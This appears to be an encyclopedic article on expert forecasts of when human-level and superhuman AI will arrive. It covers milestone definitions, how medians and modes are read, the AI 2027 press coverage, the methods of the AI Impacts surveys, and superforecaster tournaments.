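# Expert forecasts of when superhuman machine intelligence will arrive, and how they are grouped

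## What the forecasts are about and how they are stated

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually matching or exceeding people at most intellectual work. Academics collect these forecasts by surveying AI researchers, and prediction platforms gather them from amateurs and professional forecasters. The heads of AI companies give their own in interviews, and a few research groups produce them with mathematical models. The forecast dates range from 2027 to well into the next century, and commentators often group them into short, medium and long timelines.

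Readers learn little from a year alone, though. One forecaster may be predicting when a machine will be able to write software, and another when a machine will be able to do every job. Some give the most likely year, while others give the year by which they think the chance reaches 50%. Many also assume that nobody will deliberately slow the technology down, and they don't always say so.

### The milestones

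Forecasters use the word "milestone" for the event whose date they are predicting. Several of the most precise definitions come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that builds forecasting models. Its first two milestones concern work inside an AI company.

The easier of them is the Automated Coder (AC). The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a company as having reached AC when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. For modelling, the group needed a stricter test, which it gives in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). An AI qualifies if, placed in a present-day company with 5% of the company's computing power to run on, it would make coding go as fast without human coders as it would go with the human coders and no AI. Because the comparison is with people working unaided, an AI could pass even if mixed teams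 of people and AI still did better than either alone. Forecasts from early 2025 often use a harder test, the superhuman coder. This AI must match what a company could do with 30 copies of each of its coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster.

AI research involves writing code, but also choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, a skill the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, puts the threshold at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

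The milestones after that cover work of every kind, and the terms for them are less precise. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, but people set the threshold slightly differently. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term, except as a vague name for the whole set of milestones. Survey researchers often use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) defined HLMI for their respondents as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They excluded tasks, such as serving on a jury, where being human is itself an advantage.

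Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project defines a test for this based on remote work. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI must be able to fully take over any of 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. Because there might not be enough computers to do all these jobs at once, the AI only has to be able to do any tenth of them at once, using half of the country's AI hardware.

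Superintelligence is a higher bar. The same group defines it as AI that exceeds the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some people use the word more loosely. For example, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, by the blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026), argues against a forecast of TED-AI by the end of 2027 and treats it as a forecast of superintelligence in 2027. A reader who sees the word in a headline can't tell which definition the forecaster used.

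Full automation of labour (FAOL), the last milestone, is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This includes physical work such as surgery and truck driving, so it also requires capable robots.

This order of difficulty is rough, and HLMI fits it worst. Taken literally, its definition would put it next to FAOL at the far end, since a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. Survey respondents evidently don't read it that way. Grace and colleagues found that respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance only by 2116. The researchers were surprised by the gap and say they do not know what explains it. Perhaps respondents picture physical work when they read "occupation" and desk work when they read "task", or perhaps they forecast when employers will adopt the machines, against the instructions.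 The questions on labour also came after a series of questions about particular jobs, which may have made people more cautious. The HLMI date seems closer in meaning to an AGI date than its wording suggests, so it sits in the middle of the list.

A few forecasts are about transformative AI, which means AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. This milestone is defined by AI's effect on the world rather than by what the machine can do.

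People disagree about whether reaching one milestone quickly leads to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a short gap between SAR and TED-AI, because a company with automated researchers would set them to building better AI. Tadepalli replies that people with long timelines usually reject this step. They think progress from SAR to TED-AI will depend on outside factors that research inside the company cannot speed up, such as collecting data in fields other than AI research. Tadepalli finds their view plausible but has not worked it through. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research therefore bears directly on the date of SAR, but it bears on the date of TED-AI only for someone who already accepts that SAR would soon lead to it.

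### Reading a date off a spread of probability

Nobody knows what year any of these milestones will be reached, so a careful forecaster spreads 100% of the probability over the possible years. Here is an invented forecast for one milestone, made at the end of 2026.

| Year | Chance of arriving in this period | Chance of having arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
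| 2029 | 15% | 27% |
| 2030 | 12% | 39% |
| 2031 | 11% | 50% |
| 2032 | 8% | 58% |
| 2033–2035 | 15% (5% a year) | 73% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% (2% a year) | 83% |
| 2041–2050 | 7% (0.7% a year) | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | |

The right-hand column is a running total, which gives the usual summary dates. The total passes 10% during 2028, so 2028 is the 10% date. It reaches 50% at the end of 2031, which is the median date, and 90% at the end of 2050. The middle column gives the modal date, or most likely year, which is 2029 with 15%.

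The mode falls two years before the median because the distribution has a long right tail. The milestone can't arrive before the forecast begins, so only two years come before the peak in 2029, and together they hold 12% of the probability. The years after the peak continue for decades. Each holds less than 2029 does, but together they hold 73%, so the cumulative probability doesn't reach half until 2031. Under this forecast, 2029 is the most likely single year, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is only about one in four.

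The mode can also stay the same when the forecast changes. If the forecaster becomes more worried about obstacles, and moves three percentage points from 2030 and three from 2031 into the last row, the most likely year is still 2029. But the median moves later, to 2032, and the 90% date moves beyond 2050.

Real forecasts can be far more lopsided than this one. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10% date for an Automated Coder at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90% date at 2085, so the 10% date is five years before the median and the 90% date is more than fifty years after it. In reply to a reader's question, an AI Futures Project author attributed this shape to the supply of computing power and human researchers, which grows more slowly the further ahead one looks, so a delay tends to cause further delay. Evidence for a later date therefore also makes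 the forecaster less certain of the date, because the remaining probability is spread over more years.

Surveys in this field have long asked for three dates. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's questionnaire of the early 2010s, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked experts when they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents the same way. They gave the other half future years and asked for the probability by each. Both versions produced three points per person, to which they fitted a gamma distribution. Gamma distributions are skewed to the right, so the mode always comes before the median. The method itself therefore produces some of the long tail in a survey result, though it is hard to see how a symmetrical curve would be more sensible.

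### Conditions

A conditional forecast applies only if some assumption turns out to be true. The HLMI questions in the survey by Grace and colleagues included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", wording very close to Müller and Bostrom's. The FAOL questions did not, which may be another reason for the seventy-year gap.

The most important assumption in late 2026 is that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause. If governments or companies followed that advice and no SAR arrived in 2027, the forecast would not be wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

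A forecaster's median date can depend on whether the forecast assumes that nobody will slow development. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that governments will slow it, and gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if they do and a 60% chance if nobody does. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The forecaster's conditional median, which assumes no slowdown, therefore falls before the end of 2030, and the unconditional median falls after it.

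Forecasters working together have not always been clear with each other about whether their forecasts allow for political slowdowns. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that its supporting documents had implied that its forecasts did, while some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming no such slowdowns. It decided to forecast what happens if progress is as fast as technically feasible. Its dates from before and after that decision may therefore not be directly comparable.

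### Existing, being on sale, and changing the economy

Grace and colleagues told survey respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They defined an individual task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. By that standard, a milestone can be passed before anyone has built or sold the machine.

A finished system may stay out of public view for a while. According to the AI Futures Project, the AI company Anthropic deployed its model Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, and the model appeared publicly on 7 April. This six-week gap matters little for a forecast for the 2040s but much more for forecasts of SAR, where people disagree over months and the system would do its most important work inside the company.

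The wait for economic change could be much longer. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until a system with given capabilities exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the course of events. A forecaster can hold quite different views about each. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI more competent than any human expert will emerge before 2029 from an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These forecasts are consistent, but quoting only one could make it sound as though Erdil expects either upheaval within a couple of years or plenty of time before it.

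### How a modal year became a broken promise

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues told a detailed story, month by month in places, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The year in the title was their mode, meaning the year they thought most likely, and that distinction can get lost.

The *AI 2027* team's median forecasts were later than the year in the scenario's title. In *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post published alongside the scenario, Scott Alexander explained that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as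 an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one that moves faster than about four out of five the team could imagine.

At the end of December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates, and in January several newspapers reported that it had retreated from its earlier forecast. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported "about a three-year delay to the process" and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, as did TechCentral.ie.

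The group replied on 27 January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). It objected that some of the articles implied it had once been confident of 2027, and that reporters had compared its old mode with figures of a different kind from the new model. A like-for-like comparison shows a smaller but real change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers had the direction right, but they measured the change from a year that was neither man's median at the time of publication, which made a shift of roughly two and a half to three and a half years look like one of seven.

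Both outlets give 2034 as the date for superintelligence, a figure that most likely came from the model's website. At the time, the site's default display showed a single run using Lifland's median parameters, which the AI Futures Project says several papers mistook for Kokotajlo's opinion. The date wasn't Lifland's considered median either, since Lifland put the easier milestone, TED-AI, at January 2035, and superintelligence can hardly come before that.

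In a run on median parameters, the modeller sets every input to its middle value and runs the model once. The result can differ widely from the true median, which is the middle result of many runs on varied inputs. Suppose a project has two steps, each of which independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, so a run on medians finishes in two years. But both steps take one year only 36% of the time, and the median for the whole project is eleven years.

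The Independent reported a "three-year delay", but its own dates, 2027 and 2034, are seven years apart. Three years is the low end of the three-to-five-year shift that the AI Futures Project had reported for a different milestone, full coding automation. Two other dates in the same December post are also 2034, which adds to the confusion. One is the date for AGI from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch. The other is the date for an Automated Coder on Kokotajlo's settings if one trend grows more slowly than he expects.

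The group caused some of the confusion itself. It conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it has since changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. One of its members wrote in the comments under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had contacted each publication and that only one replied, denying that anything was wrong with its article.

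The supposed shift to later dates was brief. By April 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved its medians for TED-AI earlier again, by about a year and a half, and in November Lifland and colleagues subtitled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

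## Surveys of AI researchers

Academics have surveyed AI researchers about arrival dates since at least 2009. The researchers know the technology well and a survey can reach thousands of them, so other people often quote the results as what "experts" think. A quoted date such as 2047 is calculated from the researchers' answers in several steps. The survey team chooses whom to invite, a minority reply, and each respondent gives three numbers. The team fits a curve to each person's numbers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches a 50% probability. Changing almost any of these steps could change the date.

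### Müller and Bostrom's poll

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in AGI conferences, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Later surveys used a stricter definition, under which machines must beat human workers at every task.

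The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group, and a 90% chance by 2075. People from AGI conferences gave the earliest date for a 50% chance, 2040, and the most cited authors gave 2050. The results of a poll this small depend heavily on who takes part. The people from AGI conferences, who presumably think AGI is close enough to be worth working on, sent about four in ten of the replies. Only 29 of the 100 most cited authors answered.

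### Inviting everyone who has published

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run nearly the same survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than picking out experts individually. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. For 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people.

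AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains how the team tried to get answers from people with no special interest in the subject. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. It had also tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered. In October 2023, the survey received responses from 2,778 researchers, or 15% of those contacted.

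The team gives each question to a random subset of respondents, so the survey can include more questions than any one person answers. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 774 answered the one on full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
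| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* originally gave 2059 as the date by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 50% chance of arriving, and small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved that date by a year. The dates for a 10% chance are much earlier. In 2023, respondents as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance by 2037.

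The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that adding new publication venues to the survey had not caused the larger shift, because researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

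Forecasts for specific tasks changed far less than forecasts for machines doing everything. The team asked about 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay. On average, the date for a task moved only one year earlier, and for 11 tasks it moved later. A forecast several decades out can't rest on much more than a general impression of how fast the field is moving, and that impression changed in 2023.

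Another group surveyed researchers in 2019, but its results can't be used to track how forecasts changed between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports forecasts from 296 people who had presented at the same two conferences, some of whom had also taken part in the 2016 survey. It asked when machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. Doing "almost all" tasks is easier than doing "every" task, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that such rewording makes much of the data hard to compare with its own.

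The most recent AI Impacts survey, with 1,580 respondents, dates from December 2024, though the report on it came out only in September 2026. AI Impacts' website summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has "sooner than we thought" in its title but gives no new date for HLMI or FAOL. At least one forecast did not move sooner. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The year before, respondents had put it in 2050. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The familiar dates of 2047 and 2116 come from October 2023, so they predate the last three years of progress.

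### Three numbers and a curve

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points, each pairing a year with a probability. It either gives the probabilities and asks for the years (fixed probabilities) or gives the years and asks for the probabilities (fixed years). Each respondent gets the same wording throughout. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the fixed years were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

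Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depend on how the question is worded, although a perfectly consistent forecaster would describe the same probability curve under either wording. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The fixed-years wording also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Perhaps a list that runs to 40 years makes 40 years seem like a normal wait, or perhaps people asked to name a year for 50% choose a small round number. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which wording is more accurate. They give the two equal weight, which puts the combined 50% date at 2047.

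The team then fits a gamma curve to each person's three points. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches, so it usually can't go through all three points. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 40. A gamma curve that matches the 10% and 90% answers reaches 50% after about 21.5 years instead of 20. The team uses the curve that comes closest to all three points, and in a case like this the error is small.

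The choice of curve matters more when a respondent is sceptical. For example, a respondent given the fixed-years wording might answer 1% in 10 years, 5% in 20 and 20% in 40. A gamma curve fits these three points almost perfectly and reaches 50% about 73 years from now. But the respondent gave no estimate beyond year 40, so that date depends on the shape of the gamma distribution. Another type of curve could fit the same answers and give quite a different date.

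A gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent the view of a researcher who thinks there is, say, a 30% chance that HLMI will never arrive. The fitting procedure instead treats that 30% as a chance that HLMI will arrive very late.

### Averaging the curves

The survey's combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the average of 1,714 respondents' curves, each showing the probability that HLMI will have arrived by a given year. The average is taken separately for each future year, and the 50% date is the year in which it reaches 50%.

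The mean can be far from what a typical respondent thinks. For example, three respondents to a survey might give these chances of HLMI.

| | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 5% | 15% |
| Respondent B | 10% | 40% |
| Respondent C | 90% | 99% |
| Mean | 35% | 51% |
| Median | 10% | 40% |

The mean probability of HLMI by 2035 is 35%, but two of the three researchers put it at 10% or less, and the median (the middle answer) is 10%. The mean passes 50% around 2050, so a newspaper could report that researchers expect HLMI by then, even though most of these researchers think it probably won't have arrived.

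Both the mean and the median are valid averages. The mean is the chance you would give if you picked a respondent at random and trusted that person completely, so it gives weight to the confident minority's views. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and it would be the same if Respondent C had said 11% instead of 90%. The 2047 date comes from the mean, so it doesn't represent what the typical researcher thinks, which is better described by the median.

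Averaging also spreads the combined forecast out at both ends. A few confident respondents raise the mean in the early years, when most people give low chances, and a few sceptics lower it in the late years, when most give high chances. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a mean chance of 10% by 2027. The mean would be the same if a tenth of the respondents had been certain and the rest had given no chance at all. The actual answers were less extreme, but they varied enormously.

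The published graphs can hide how much respondents disagree. Grace and colleagues explain that the band around the average curve is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because a bigger sample let them measure the average more precisely, so it isn't evidence of growing agreement. Respondents may not realise how much they disagree. When the team asked 671 of them how far their view on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

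### The seventy-year gap between tasks and occupations

The puzzling gap between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) also exceeded 60 years in the surveys before 2023. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent could notice and correct the contradiction.

The survey has some evidence against the idea that the word "occupation" makes people think of physical work. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to name an existing job they thought would be among the last machines could do. Many evidently thought of people like themselves rather than manual workers, since the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare had 56 and management had 49.

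The order of the questions is a more convincing explanation, partly because it applies only to the FAOL group. Those respondents had just answered questions about several particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had then tried to name the hardest job they could think of. FAOL requires machines to master every occupation, so its date depends on the last one they master. The HLMI group never had to look for a hardest task and may simply have pictured a generally capable machine.

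The question about full automation of labor (FAOL) can be mistaken for one about when employers will have adopted the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Researchers answering a fifteen-minute survey could misread the question in the same way.

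Curve fitting probably adds to the gap. The fixed-years questions usually stop at 50 years, or 2073 for the 2023 survey. The FAOL date of 2116 is 43 years later, so for many respondents who got this wording, it depends on the shape of the fitted gamma curve rather than any answer they gave.

A separate set of questions gives some support to the earlier date. The team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for FAOL. The method is crude because it assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, and human-level performance in one area is less than HLMI.

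### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Most people who quote the 2023 survey give the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and leave out the one for full automation of labor (FAOL). In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the individual answers, treating the two questions as two attempts to ask about the same event. More people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight. He then reported the median respondent's probability for each year, whereas the original analysis had reported the mean.

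In Adamczewski's analysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%.

The original HLMI result was a 50% chance by 2047, while the combined result here is a 20% chance by 2048. The chance is lower because adding the FAOL answers brings in many people who expect a much longer wait, and switching to the median reduces the influence of people who are confident it will happen soon. The headline also replaces the 50% date with a 55-year period, during which the median expert goes from thinking the event unlikely to thinking it likely.

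Whether to combine the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) depends on what you want to know. If they describe the same event, there is no good reason to quote only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two. But if the FAOL answers are partly about robots and hiring decisions, combining them with the HLMI answers gives a worse estimate of when AI will be able to do most intellectual work. The respondents didn't choose between the two dates, so a careful writer would mention both.

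### From human-level to vastly superhuman AI

The surveys ask about superintelligence separately from these dates, by having respondents suppose that HLMI exists and estimate what happens next. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question a decade earlier and got medians of 10% and 75%.

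AI Impacts also asked about global technological progress. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that it would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance after thirty years. Respondents also rated the argument that an intelligence explosion would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" (41% to 60%) of being broadly correct.

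The typical researcher takes an intelligence explosion seriously but expects the step from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to vastly superhuman AI to take longer than two years. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved fourteen years earlier, but the median answers about what would follow it stayed the same, except for one that rose from 50% to 60%.

These answers give a rough idea of when researchers expect superintelligence. If there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and a 60% chance of vastly superhuman AI within thirty years of HLMI, then the chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2077 is at least 0.5 × 60%, or 30%. It would be somewhat higher, since HLMI could come after 2047 and still lead to vastly superhuman AI before 2077. The calculation mixes a mean with a median, so it should not carry much weight, but it shows that reporting 2047 as the year researchers expect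 superintelligence is misleading.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) concerns the 85% who didn't answer. One reader argued in a comment that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* likewise suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm.

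AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. This is a fair point, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample. AI Impacts has better evidence on who answered. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few could have quit over the questions on extinction. Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median risk of extinction or similar disaster as all respondents, 5%.

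These replies mainly address risk, because the criticisms did. There is less evidence about the dates. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the others. Correcting for this difference alone would make the forecast slightly earlier. The comparison with 2022 is a little less reliable, because only 73% of respondents finished that year's survey. AI Impacts suggests a better test, paying some people much more than $50 and seeing how the extra respondents differ.

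Another objection is that AI researchers have no record as forecasters. Grace and colleagues largely accept this, noting that specialists often forecast badly even in their own subject and that when respondents disagree this widely, most of them must be wrong. But they argue that the average of many poor guesses can still be quite accurate. This works when the errors are independent and cancel out, but surveying more people does not correct an error they all share. Researchers read the same papers and see the same product launches, and a thirteen-year shift in fourteen months suggests that they tend to change their minds together.

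AI Impacts also argues that governments have to guess about the future whether or not they admit it, and that it is better to use the guesses of thousands of well-informed people than those of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to run the survey, but not to plan around 2047. The group doesn't claim otherwise, and describes the forecasts as rough estimates.

Objections about wording are harder to answer. Asking for years instead of probabilities moves the HLMI date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it by 69. The commentary *AI Impacts Survey* called the results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". To its credit, AI Impacts found most of these contradictions itself by deliberately asking the same thing in different ways, and it published the differences. But averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't show which one, if either, is right.

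Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves. The questions have stayed almost the same since 2016, so any bias from their wording should affect each survey similarly. The 2023 shift toward earlier dates was also large enough to show despite the wording. Even respondents given the fixed-years version, which produces later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 figure.

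## Forecasting panels and public prediction platforms

Most researchers in the AI Impacts surveys answered once, for a flat fee, and nobody knows which of them forecast well. The organisers of forecasting panels and prediction platforms try to improve on this by questioning the same people repeatedly, so they can tell whether an average moved because people changed their minds or because different people replied. They also collect written reasons for the forecasts, reward accuracy, and recruit some participants with a known forecasting record.

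Many of those participants are superforecasters. The name comes from tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran in the 2010s, and most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one of those years. They earned the title mainly on political and economic questions that resolved fairly soon. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, cautions that there is little evidence of the same skill on technical subjects such as AI, or on dates decades away. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

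Rewarding accuracy requires a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 70%, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 50% would give 0.25 and saying 100% would give 0.30, so hedging and overstating confidence both worsen the expected score. But organisers can't score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the deadline passes, and few participants will put in much effort for a prize that may be decades away.

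### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Over four stages, participants worked in teams to refine their own forecasts and their written reasons. The institute gave prizes for reasons that helped other people forecast better.

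For long-run questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The organisers can pay out immediately because they only need the other forecasts. The method relies on the assumption that careful people tend to converge on the truth, so the best guess at their answer is also a good guess at what will happen. But if they all share a mistake, the method rewards predicting that mistake.

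The tournament's most direct question about AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the early expert poll with Müller, would say by a given year that AGI exists. Naming a judge avoids a long definition, but it means forecasters must also predict Bostrom's judgment. The medians were as follows.

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
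| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

If we interpolate linearly between the last two columns, the superforecasters reach 50% in about 2077 and the experts as a whole in about 2056. Most of the 169 participants didn't answer this question, and the AI experts' median comes from only five people, which makes it little better than anecdotal evidence.

More people answered a question about when "advanced AI" would arrive. A single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges tried to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and experts gave a median of 2046. The superforecasters expected a machine to pass these tests well before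 Bostrom would call any system AGI.

Over the tournament's months of discussion, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the spread fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among AI experts, though with only five experts, one person changing their mind could have caused that increase.

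In their written reasons, participants who expected AGI sooner pointed to the speed of recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvement that AI systems had shown as developers gave them more data and computing power. Those who expected it later thought these laws might stop holding, so that researchers would need new breakthroughs. Some teams also noted that people who had spent a long time thinking about the question tended to give earlier dates. This could be because they were better informed, or because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to spend time on the question.

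A follow-up survey cast doubt on how settled these views were. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave 13%. The same group's answers to the Bostrom question imply roughly 42% by 2070, again assuming the probability rises in a straight line. The stricter definition explains some of that gap, but answers within the follow-up were also inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Hadshar notes that the follow-up offered no reward for accuracy and involved no teamwork. Superforecasters are evidently as sensitive to wording as the AI researchers in the AI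 Impacts surveys.

Even among forecasters with good records, the results depend on who takes part. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. Less than three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by then. The definitions differ, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two forecasts, but these differences alone probably don't explain a thirtyfold gap.

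The tournament still matters because it produced the first AI timeline forecasts that superforecasters made with a reward for accuracy. Its weakness is its age, since participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT's release. The institute scored the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

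### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025. The institute surveys the same people roughly every month, asking five or six questions each time, and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, or waves, and the participants.

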